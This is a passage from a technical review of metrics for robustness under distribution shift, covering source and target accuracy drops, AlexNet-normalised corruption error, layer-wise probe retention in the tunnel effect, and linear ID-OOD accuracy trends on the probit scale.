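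When every domain serves equally as source and target, SS and TT have the same average, so the source drop and the target drop do too. The averages diverge when researchers pick only hard targets. In an invented example from Calderon and colleagues, with three domains and six shifts, both drops average 2.5 points. Over the three shifts towards a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop averages 1.7. This gap is their main objection to judging robustness by source drops on "challenge sets", test sets built to be difficult.

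They also show when the target drop gives a steadier estimate. If source and target are drawn independently from the same pool of domains, then

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 × [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

The target drop therefore varies less whenever ST follows the target's difficulty more closely than the source's. This held in all seven tasks. In question generation with fine-tuned models, the standard deviation was 2.29 points for the source drop and 0.46 for the target drop. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, but prefer the target drop if only one is available.

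Another of their results supports that preference. They measured how much word frequencies differ between domains, a distance that does not depend on any model's score. In sentiment analysis with fine-tuned models, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. In most other tasks, it was only weakly related to either drop.

The target drop is difficult to measure mainly because it requires enough labelled target data to train a model. Too little data can even reverse the drop's sign. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 source examples scores 75 on the target, and one trained on 10,000 target examples would score 80. If researchers have only 500 target examples and their model reaches 70, they will calculate a target drop of −5 instead of 5. Calderon and colleagues avoided this by equalising the training sets, which is rarely possible outside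 a benchmark.

They also kept the mix of labels the same across domains, and relaxing that condition made the worst cases much worse. When the share of unanswerable questions varied between 5% and 40%, the largest target drop for one model, RoBERTa-large, rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points. Its average drop stayed below half a point because gains on some domains offset losses on others.

### The in-distribution baselines in WILDS

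Koh and colleagues had earlier made the same argument about difficulty, using the example of wheat detection. Their model learns to detect wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is tested on fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields are harder, even a model trained on them would score lower there than the original model scores on European fields. They therefore prefer to measure ID performance on the target distribution, using a model trained on it. They describe five ways to set up an ID baseline.

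| Setting | Training data for the ID score | Test data for the ID score | Example | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | None in WILDS | – | – |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target | Target | Wheat heads | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Train-to-train | Source | Source | Animals in camera-trap photographs | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Average | All groups | All groups | Toxic comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
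| Random split | Source and target, shuffled | Source and target, shuffled | Properties of molecules | 34.4 | 27.2 |

The first setting gives TT, and its gap is the target drop. Koh and colleagues never used it, because a fair comparison needs as much target training data as source training data. Their usual compromise is mixed-to-test, which replaces some source training examples with target examples and keeps the training set about the same size. The test images are then comparable, so harder fields do not explain the 13.7-point gap for wheat. The gap may understate the loss, since a model that has to fit both continents could score lower than one trained only on North America.

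Train-to-train is the ordinary source drop. Koh and colleagues consider it reasonable when a dataset has many interchangeable domains split at random, such as 323 camera traps, because the two sides should then be about equally hard. They also used it for the tumour slides, which come from only five hospitals, so that gap does not control for how hard the new hospital's slides are. But some of the networks that Miller and colleagues trained reached about 95% on those slides, so difficulty cannot explain most of the fall.

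The "average" setting compares the model's performance across all groups with its performance on the worst-served ones. In a dataset of product reviews, average accuracy was 71.9%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8%. Such a gap appears whenever accuracy varies between people, even if the training and test populations are identical. It measures unequal performance, so it is not directly comparable with the gap for wheat. A random split has a different weakness, because its test set mixes source and target data and may be easier or harder than the target data alone.

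### Human accuracy

ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, too few to train a comparable 1,000-class model, but human accuracy offers another way to check whether it is harder than ImageNet. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of the authors labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together. They had practised on other ImageNet images but not on ImageNetV2, and they used a 400-page guide to the classes. Any valid label counted as correct, because about 18% of ImageNet's test images have more than one.

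Each person's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets, and one person scored slightly higher on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-152, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. A much stronger model trained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. Taori and colleagues cite the human result as a reason to expect an ideal robust classifier to score about the same on both sets.

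This seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that much of the original drop came from how the new images were selected. They showed each image to 40 crowd workers, and on average 85.2% accepted the label for ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2 images. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. An image with several valid labels can make a crowd worker doubt the official one, but the scoring Shankar and colleagues used accepts any valid label. That scoring also reduced the models' drops from at least 11 points to between 5 and 8. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on each person's gap is about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so a small difference in difficulty could have gone unnoticed.

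The human result proves that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets. It is weaker evidence about what a particular network would have scored without the shift, because two sets of images may be equally easy for people but not for a network.

### Dividing by a fixed reference model

A reference model can also adjust for difficulty if researchers test it on the same shifted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used AlexNet, an early deep network, in this way. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's test images at five levels of severity. For each corruption c, the corruption error is

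CE_c = (model's error on c, summed over severities) / (AlexNet's error on c, summed over severities)

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

The choice of baseline can change which model ranks higher, because the baseline sets each corruption's weight in the average. The choice of anchors in reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, two of which appear below alongside two invented models.

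| Model | Error with Gaussian noise | Error with altered brightness | Plain average | Average after division by AlexNet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 100.0 |
| X | 70% | 40% | 55.0% | 74.9 |
| Y | 64% | 45% | 54.5% | 76.0 |

Model Y has the lower plain average error, and dividing by the errors of a baseline that is always wrong would give the same result. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts Model X ahead, because AlexNet makes fairly few errors on images with altered brightness, so each error there counts for more. Every paper also has to use the same baseline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that studies have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it specifies whose AlexNet figures it uses and also reports the plain average error.

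Since mCE never subtracts a model's error on clean images, a generally better classifier gets a lower mCE even if corruption costs it just as many points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version:

Relative CE_c = (rise in the model's error from clean images to c) / (rise in AlexNet's error from clean images to c)

The relative mCE is again the average over corruptions. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, so by this measure it degrades slightly more than AlexNet, although it makes far fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks.

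That conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 11.4%, a loss of 45 points. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to about 29%, a loss of 47 points, if we calculate the lower figure from its published corruption error. ResNet-50 therefore does slightly worse on the relative measure, but it retains about 38% of its clean accuracy, compared with 20% for AlexNet. AlexNet could lose at most 56.5 points, because that was its clean accuracy.

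A model gets a good relative mCE if corruption raises its error only slightly, whatever its error on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a much better relative mCE, at 92.8. It also has the lower mCE, at 73.4, so its better relative score is not just a result of its higher error on clean images. The relative score alone could not have shown this, because a classifier that guessed at random would score about zero, the same as a model that corruption does not affect.

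The relative version changes the weights further. Altered brightness raises AlexNet's error by 13 points, while impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, raises it by 49. An extra point of error under altered brightness therefore counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise, compared with 1.6 times as much in the ordinary mCE.

### Quality and stability from one ratio

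Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, use one formula with two different references. Their models predict where vehicles will go next, and the measures are errors, such as the distance in metres between the predicted and actual final positions. For each measure they calculate

ratio = reference's error / model's error

so a value above 1 means that the model beats the reference. If the reference is a small "naive" network that sees only the vehicle's past path, without a map or other road users, they call the result quality. If it is the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split of the data, with no deliberate shift, they call the result stability.

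One of their three benchmarks holds out unusual road layouts for testing. On these roads, a model called Wayformer has a final-position error of 2.93 metres, compared with 7.68 metres for the naive network, which gives a quality ratio of 2.62. Wayformer's error on the random split is 2.33 metres, which gives a stability ratio of 0.79. Its result on the unusual roads is therefore a large success by the quality ratio, but a loss of about a fifth by the stability ratio.

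For their overall scores, Navarro and colleagues combine five error measures on familiar and held-out scenes. These are the averages over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive network | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a Spearman correlation of −0.8. The naive network is the most stable and the least accurate. Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor can degrade little because "it had little to lose". Stability alone would mislead someone choosing a model to avoid collisions, because the predictions of AutoBot, the least stable of the five, had the lowest collision rate on the held-out scenes of every benchmark.

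Stability has the same weakness as the source drop, because it compares errors from two different test sets. The held-out roads in this benchmark are mostly straight, and the naive network's final-position error is 7.68 metres on them, compared with 10.69 on the random split. Quality compares both models on the same roads, but it depends on how well the reference model performs there. Wayformer's quality ratio for final position falls from 4.59 on the random split to 2.62 on the held-out roads, more because the naive network improves than because Wayformer gets worse.

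Small differences in the table may also be noise. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark, so they cannot separate the effect of a shift from variation between training runs. Each score is also the geometric mean of the ratios for familiar and held-out scenes, so a model with a ratio of 1.25 on familiar scenes and 0.80 on held-out ones would score 1, the same as a model that did not change.

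Navarro and colleagues regard the choice of baseline as an open problem. A constant-velocity predictor would be easy to interpret, but it performs so poorly that differences between learned models become less informative. A small learned network is a more useful baseline, but an improvement over it is harder to interpret.

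## Retention and correlation across the layers of one network

An earlier layer of the same network can also serve as a baseline. If a probe at that layer classifies new data more accurately than a probe near the end, the later layers have made useful information harder to extract, and the gap between the two accuracies measures how much. Both probes are tested on the same images, so the gap can't be due to a harder test set.

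### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and attached a linear probe to every layer. In a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the final ID accuracy. The remaining layers added almost nothing to that accuracy. The researchers call the first part of such a network the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

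The tunnel layers still draw the features of same-class images closer together, and they reduce the number of independent directions in which the features vary until it is close to the number of training classes. This does not harm a classifier that only has to separate those classes, but it can remove differences that matter for other data. To test this, Masarczyk and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The probes' OOD accuracy fell in the tunnel, and in most experiments it was highest at the last layer before the tunnel.

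By one definition, the tunnel starts at the layer where ID accuracy reaches 95% or 98% of its final value. For ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the 95% threshold gives layer 20 and the 98% threshold gives layer 29. Neither threshold measures how much the tunnel reduces OOD accuracy. Using ID accuracy can also misplace the start. In one 17-layer network, Harun and colleagues found that OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9, but ID accuracy did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14.

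### Retention relative to the best layer

Harun and colleagues therefore based their measures on OOD accuracy. Their 64 networks came from three families: VGG and ResNet, which are convolutional, and vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained 52 of the networks on ImageNet-100 or parts of it, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. Each network had 10 to 33 layers to probe, for a total of 956. Each layer had one ID probe and eight OOD probes, giving the 8,604 probes. Each measure has 512 values, one for each pair of network and OOD dataset.

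They call their main measure "% OOD performance retained". For one network and one OOD dataset, the calculation has four steps:

1. Measure OOD probe accuracy at every layer up to the penultimate one, which is the last before the network's own classifier.
2. Find the highest of these accuracies, a_m.
3. Take the accuracy at the penultimate layer, a_p.
4. Calculate r = 100 × a_p / a_m.

This r is unrelated to Pearson's r, so "best-layer retention" is a clearer name. When the best layer comes before the penultimate one, Harun and colleagues treat it as the start of the tunnel.

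The 11-layer network that scored 70.6% on flowers retained 92.7% of its best layer's score, which implies that its best layer scored about 76.2%. A 17-layer network, trained on smaller images and without augmentation, retained only 27.7%, scoring 15.0% on flowers at its penultimate layer and about 54.2% at its best layer.

Best-layer retention compares two OOD accuracies, a_p and a_m, so despite its name it is not a share of ID accuracy. For the same 11-layer network, OOD accuracy on STL-10 was 85.4% and ID accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 83.0%, a ratio of 102.9%. Its best-layer retention on STL-10 was 100%, because no earlier layer did better than the penultimate one. A best-layer retention of 70% means that a probe at the penultimate layer reaches 70% of the accuracy that a probe at the best layer reaches on the same new data, not that the network lost 30% of its accuracy when the data changed.

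Harun and colleagues averaged each network's retention over its eight OOD datasets and sorted the networks by the strength of their tunnels:

| Average best-layer retention | Tunnel | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | Negligible | 4 |
| 90% to below 95% | Weak | 8 |
| 80% to below 90% | Medium | 13 |
| Below 80% | Strong | 39 |

The number of strong tunnels, 39, partly reflects which networks the researchers chose to train. Half of the 64 networks were trained without augmentation and 40 used only 32 × 32 pixel images. Both conditions tended to lower retention. In later slides, Harun and colleagues say the four networks in the top group have no tunnel, but "negligible tunnel" is more accurate because each retained less than 100% on at least some datasets.

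### Augmentation and pretrained networks

Harun and colleagues compared 256 pairs of results from networks trained with and without augmentation, which here meant altering the training images with random crops and horizontal flips. Average best-layer retention was 78.41% with augmentation and 64.26% without it. The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.37, which means that a randomly chosen result with augmentation shows higher retention than a randomly chosen one without it roughly two times in three.

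The benefit of augmentation varied a lot between networks. For ResNet-18 trained on 32 × 32 images, augmentation raised average retention from 41.3% to 71.8% and doubled OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer, from 16.9% to 34.9%. For the smallest ViT at the same image size, retention was 95.3% without augmentation and 95.9% with it, and OOD accuracy stayed at about 32%.

The direction of the average effect is fairly convincing, but its size and the reported p-value (below 0.001) are less certain. The 256 pairs come from only 32 pairs of networks, each tested on eight datasets, so they are not independent. Some pairs also differed in training length. The smallest ViT, for instance, was trained for 100 passes through the data without augmentation and 40 with it, so comparing its two versions does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

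Harun and colleagues also probed eight publicly available networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, some of them by self-supervision, which means without using the image labels. The table gives averages over eight OOD datasets.

| Network | OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer | Best-layer retention |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B (self-supervised) | 72.81% | 99.74% |
| MUGS ViT-B (self-supervised) | 83.09% | 99.45% |
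| MAE ViT-B (self-supervised) | 63.32% | 97.94% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 70.79% | 96.18% |
| ConvNeXt V1 (supervised) | 71.80% | 95.85% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (self-supervised) | 72.37% | 95.38% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 (self-supervised) | 58.81% | 86.20% |
| ResNet-50 (supervised) | 63.90% | 82.00% |

Six of the eight networks have negligible tunnels. The paper describes the tunnels in the two ResNet-50s as weak, though they count as medium under its own cut-offs. The supervised ResNet-50's retention also varied widely around its average. It retained 99.8% on STL-10 but only 37.3% on a dataset of aircraft types, where its penultimate layer reached 17.2% and its best layer about 46%.

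Harun and colleagues revised the tunnel hypothesis because of these results. They propose that more diverse training data shorten the tunnel and that enough diversity removes it. The results for the pretrained networks are consistent with this, but they don't show that diversity is the cause, because those networks differ from the 64 smaller ones in architecture, training method and type of augmentation as well as in data.

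The later paper *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) probed a ViT about the size of ViT-B, also pretrained on ImageNet, and found that the last layers tended to lose more than a "negligible" amount of accuracy under distribution shift.

### Correlation between the ID and OOD curves

Best-layer retention uses two points on the OOD curve and none on the ID curve. Harun and colleagues' second measure is the Pearson correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across all layers up to the penultimate one. The correlation is close to 1 if both accuracies rise together across these layers, and lower if OOD accuracy falls while ID accuracy keeps rising.

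A high correlation can still coexist with a strong tunnel, as in this invented network:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 |

OOD accuracy peaks at 50% in layer 4 and falls to 35% in the last layer, so best-layer retention is 70%. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across all layers is still about 0.75. Layer 1 is far below the average on both curves and contributes 69% of the sum in the correlation's numerator, so the shared rise in the early layers outweighs the later divergence. The correlation across layers 4 to 7 alone is −0.91.

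The correlation also depends on which layers researchers include. Leaving out layer 1 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.38. Adding three more layers with the same accuracies as layer 7 lowers it to 0.61. Best-layer retention is 70% in every case.

The two measures can rank real networks differently by tunnel strength. Harun and colleagues trained 12 ResNets and 12 ViTs on ImageNet-100, with the same mix of image sizes and augmentation settings. The ResNets had lower average retention than the ViTs (69.0% against 81.7%) but a higher average correlation (0.89 against 0.85). Both measures rise with augmentation, with the average correlation increasing from 0.77 to 0.86.

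Harun and colleagues use the correlation to detect whether the curves diverge, not to measure the loss. Within one network, the correlation is a weak basis for statistical inference because it rests on only 10 to 33 points, and each layer computes its output from the layers before it, so neighbouring points tend to be similar. A standard significance test assumes independent points and would overstate the evidence.

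### Noise in the highest accuracy

The penultimate layer is one of the candidates for best layer, so best-layer retention can't exceed 100%. Some of the published 95% intervals extend above 100%, such as 99.29–100.19% for DINO, because they are symmetric around the average over eight datasets and don't account for this limit.

A more important problem is that the highest of several noisy accuracies tends to be too high. Suppose the probes on all 15 layers of a network have a true accuracy of 50%, and researchers test each probe on 1,176 images, the size of one of Harun and colleagues' OOD test sets. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 15 would average about 52.5%, and retention would be around 95% even though the network has no tunnel.

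The true bias is probably smaller, because the probes for all layers share the same test images and their errors partly coincide. The bias grows with the number of layers, which puts deeper networks at a slight disadvantage. Noise of this size could move a network from the negligible group to the weak one, but it could not produce a retention of 41%.

One remedy is to choose the best layer on a separate validation set. *What do your logits know?* (2026) does this in a study of the information available at different stages of a model, and reports that the best layer was usually an intermediate one, but the last layer was typically about as good. If researchers chose the layer this way and measured both accuracies on fresh test data, retention could exceed 100% by chance, and errors in the two directions could cancel out in an average.

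### Level of accuracy and choice of layers

A network can have high retention because all of its layers generalise poorly. Halving every OOD accuracy in the invented example changes neither its retention of 70% nor its correlation of 0.75. Two of the four networks with negligible tunnels were versions of the smallest ViT, with an ID accuracy of about 36% and an average OOD accuracy of about 32%. A 17-layer VGG network trained with augmentation on images of the same size retained only 86.4% but had an average OOD accuracy of 46.7%.

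The pretrained networks show the same problem. MAE ViT-B and the supervised ResNet-50 have almost the same OOD accuracy, at 63.3% and 63.9%, but their retention is 97.9% and 82.0%. On average, someone who plans to attach a classifier to the penultimate layer has little reason to prefer either network. The ResNet-50's lower retention does show that an earlier layer would work better on some datasets. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring 20 pretrained networks on penultimate-layer probe accuracy, without dividing by the best layer's accuracy.

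Best-layer retention also depends on which layers researchers probe, because probing an extra layer can raise the highest accuracy but never lower it. Harun and colleagues probed every convolutional layer of the pretrained ResNet-50s but only one layer in each block of the pretrained ConvNeXts, so they had more chances to find a better layer in the ResNet-50s.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed up to eight locations inside each block of 15 vision models, on 18 datasets. The best location was most often an intermediate step inside the last block, rather than the block's output. A study that probed only block outputs would have missed the accuracy at that step and reported a higher retention.

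### Ratios and differences in later studies

Later studies still compare the best layer with the last, but calculate the gap differently. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) define "OOD generalization loss" as the normalised difference between the best layer's OOD probe accuracy and the final layer's. If the divisor is the best accuracy, this loss is 100% minus best-layer retention. In their experiments, the loss was 6% for a standard ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet-100 and 52% when the network's logits (the raw class scores it converts into probabilities) were smaller at the start of training.

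Those losses correspond to retention of 94% and 48%. Harun and colleagues' ResNet-34s, trained on the same dataset at full resolution, retained 65% without augmentation and 79% with it. Differences in training set-up and OOD tests probably account for much of the gap between the two studies, so a single retention figure for the ResNet-34 architecture would be unreliable. Low retention isn't bad for every purpose. Masarczyk and colleagues found that networks with smaller initial logits were better at detecting OOD inputs, although their last layers were worse for classifying them.

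Odonnat and colleagues subtract instead of dividing. Their "oracle gain" is the highest accuracy at any probed location minus the accuracy at the output of the last block, in percentage points. They call it an oracle because finding the best location requires the test scores, which makes it an upper bound on what a user could gain. Here are two of their results for a supervised ViT, with best-layer retention calculated from them:

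| Dataset | Last block's output | Best location | Oracle gain | Best-layer retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs of food) | 73.2% | 82.0% | 8.8 points | 89% |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.7 points | 44% |

Probing the last block instead of the best location loses more accuracy on Food-101 when the loss is measured as a difference, but far more on RxRx1 when it is measured as a ratio. Even the best location gives very low accuracy on RxRx1. The difference is more useful for choosing a location to probe because it reflects the number of extra correct answers.

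Odonnat and colleagues found that the average gain was larger on datasets with a higher average probe error, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This follows partly from the definitions, since one model already scored 99.7% on flowers and could not have gained more than 0.3 points at any other location. In another experiment, where this limit matters less, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the gain grew and the best location moved to earlier layers.

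Gains were also smaller for model families pretrained on more data. Using the best location removed 15.7% of the remaining errors for supervised ViTs and 7.6% for DINOv3, a recent self-supervised family with the most pretraining data of the four tested. These figures are shares of the remaining errors, so the ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The families also differ in training method and architecture, and the researchers present the pattern as an observation, not proof of a cause.

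### What a retrained probe can detect

Best-layer retention depends on linear probes, so a fall could mean that a layer has lost information or that the information remains in a form that a linear classifier can't use. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) tested this by replacing linear probes with small neural networks on corrupted CIFAR images. The more flexible probes improved accuracy at intermediate layers, especially the third from last, but on average helped little or not at all at the last layer. This suggests that linear probes do not fully explain the last layer's disadvantage.

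An existing classifier may fail on new data where a retrained probe succeeds. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this in models that control robots from images and instructions. It compares probes trained and tested on familiar scenes, the same probes tested on altered scenes, and new probes trained and tested on the altered scenes. For information about the robot's end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of its arm), the probes carried over from familiar scenes did worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons. Retraining recovered part of the loss, so much of the information was still present in a form the original probes could not decode. A measure based only on retrained probes would have missed that failure.

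## Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across models

A correlation across models, rather than layers, measures whether the models that do best on ID data also do best on OOD data. If the models lie close to a line on a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, a model's ID accuracy also predicts how accurate it will be after the shift.

### Fitting the line

The usual procedure follows Miller and colleagues:

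1. Train or collect a range of models that learned from the same ID data.
2. Test every model on an ID test set and an OOD test set with the same classes.
3. Convert both accuracies to probits or logits.
4. Fit a straight line and report its slope, intercept and R², with intervals for the accuracies.

The ID and OOD test sets don't always have the same classes. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, but CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys. Miller and colleagues removed the frog and monkey images from the test sets and prevented the models from answering "frog", so every model chose among the same nine classes on both sets.

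On the probit scale, the line is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Three ImageNet models from Recht and colleagues are enough to show the arithmetic, though far too few to establish a trend.

| Model | ImageNet | Probit | ImageNetV2 | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.164 | 44.0% | −0.151 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 0.782 | 67.0% | 0.440 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.950 | 72.2% | 0.589 |

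Least squares gives a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of −0.30. For a fourth model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the probit is 0.524. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.19, or about 58% accuracy on ImageNetV2. A model with 50% ID accuracy has a probit of zero, so its predicted OOD probit is the intercept, which converts to 38% accuracy. If the shift did not change the models' accuracy, the slope would be 1 and the intercept 0.

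Miller and colleagues draw a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion, around each accuracy. CIFAR-10.1, a replication of the CIFAR-10 test set, has only about 2,000 images, so a model that scores 80% on it has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. These intervals don't measure uncertainty in the slope. Researchers can estimate that by resampling the models, preferably in whole families, because versions of the same network aren't independent evidence.

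R² does not measure the typical prediction error in accuracy points. Miller and colleagues therefore also propose a stricter criterion, under which every model's OOD accuracy must lie within a fixed distance of the fitted curve. For shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they conjecture that all models trained in the standard way on the ID data alone lie within one percentage point of the curve.

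### Accuracy on the line

"Accuracy on the Line" (2021) gave the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy its name. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, with models ranging from nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression to modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. On most of the distribution shifts, a single line fitted both old and new methods.

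| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² (probit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, photographs from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
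| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | – | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |
| Tumour slides | New hospital | – | 0.40 |

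The low values have different explanations. The camera-trap scores average over animal species, many of which have ten or fewer test images, so each score is imprecise. When Miller and colleagues held one training setting fixed, the interval of every model except AlexNet touched the fitted line, so noise in the scores may account for much of the scatter. The tumour slides are a clearer exception, because averaging ten training runs of each network left R² at 0.39, so random variation between runs does not explain the scatter.

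Miller and colleagues also varied training factors one at a time. They tested a network on CIFAR-10.2 after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained others on between 1,000 and 40,000 images. Longer training and more data of the same kind moved models along the same line, so for this shift, either change raises OOD accuracy by about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts.

The probit scale raised R² from 0.98 to 1.00, after rounding, on both ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2. The change looks small because R² was already high. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives the prediction errors for 66 ImageNet models. The largest distance from the line was 4.4 points with ordinary accuracies and 1.0 on the probit scale.

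### Why a line can appear on the probit scale

Older theory typically gives an upper bound on the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy, based on some measure of the distance between the two distributions. Models could scatter anywhere within that bound, so the theory did not predict these lines. Miller and colleagues therefore worked out a simple case in which a line appears.

Their example has two equally common classes, labelled y = −1 and y = 1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. Within class y, this sum has a normal distribution with mean yθᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the sum has the same sign as y, so

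ID accuracy = Φ(m), where m = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

The margin m is the number of standard deviations between the centre of a class and the classifier's boundary, and it equals the probit of the accuracy.

The shift changes the mean from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation from σ to γσ. The new margin is

m′ = θᵀ(αμ + βΔ) / (γσ‖θ‖) = (α/γ)m + (β/γσ) × θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

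The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, and it is the slope of the line. The last term varies between classifiers, but it is small when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is no more than

(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The argument requires the classifier's weights to be independent of Δ. If an adversary chose Δ after seeing the models, or if the pretraining data contained information about Δ, the points could fall off the line.

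Suppose that α = 0.7, β = 0.5, and γ and σ are both 1. Without the small error term, classifiers with ID accuracies of 70%, 90% and 99% have OOD accuracies of 64.3%, 81.5% and 94.8%. These results form a curve on ordinary axes, because raising ID accuracy from 70% to 90% adds 17 percentage points of OOD accuracy, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 13. On probit axes, they form a line with a slope of 0.7. With 100,000 dimensions, the 95% limit on the error term changes the OOD accuracy of 81.5% by only about 0.1 percentage points. With 100 dimensions, the same limit gives a range of 77.7% to 84.9%.

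This derivation explains why the line is straight better than it explains where the line lies. In the Gaussian case the intercept is close to zero, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy, which is chance for two classes, also has about 50% OOD accuracy. The intercept for the three ImageNet models was −0.30, and with 1,000 classes there is no reason for 50% ID accuracy to correspond to 50% OOD accuracy.

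The derivation also suggests that a line should fail when a shift adds the same noise to features of different scales. Suppose classifier A uses a feature with class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while classifier B uses one with means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a margin of 1 and an ID accuracy of 84.1%. If the shift adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, A's accuracy falls to 81.4% and B's to 57.8%. The noise is small compared with A's feature and large compared with B's, so no single slope applies to both. If the noise instead has half of each feature's original standard deviation, both accuracies fall to 81.4%.

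Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction gave the R² of 0.44 in the table. Adding noise with the same covariance as the images, so that it varied most in the directions where the images vary most, raised R² to 0.93. Photographs are not Gaussian and most of the models were not linear, so the derivation is only an analogy for real networks, but it correctly predicted which kind of noise would give the closer linear fit.

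### Similar mistakes as an alternative explanation

Mania and Sra start from how real models make mistakes, without assuming a particular distribution for the images. Image classifiers tend to get the same images right, and a more accurate model usually gets most of the images right that a weaker one does. They measured, for each pair among 66 ImageNet models, the share of images that only the weaker model classified correctly. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

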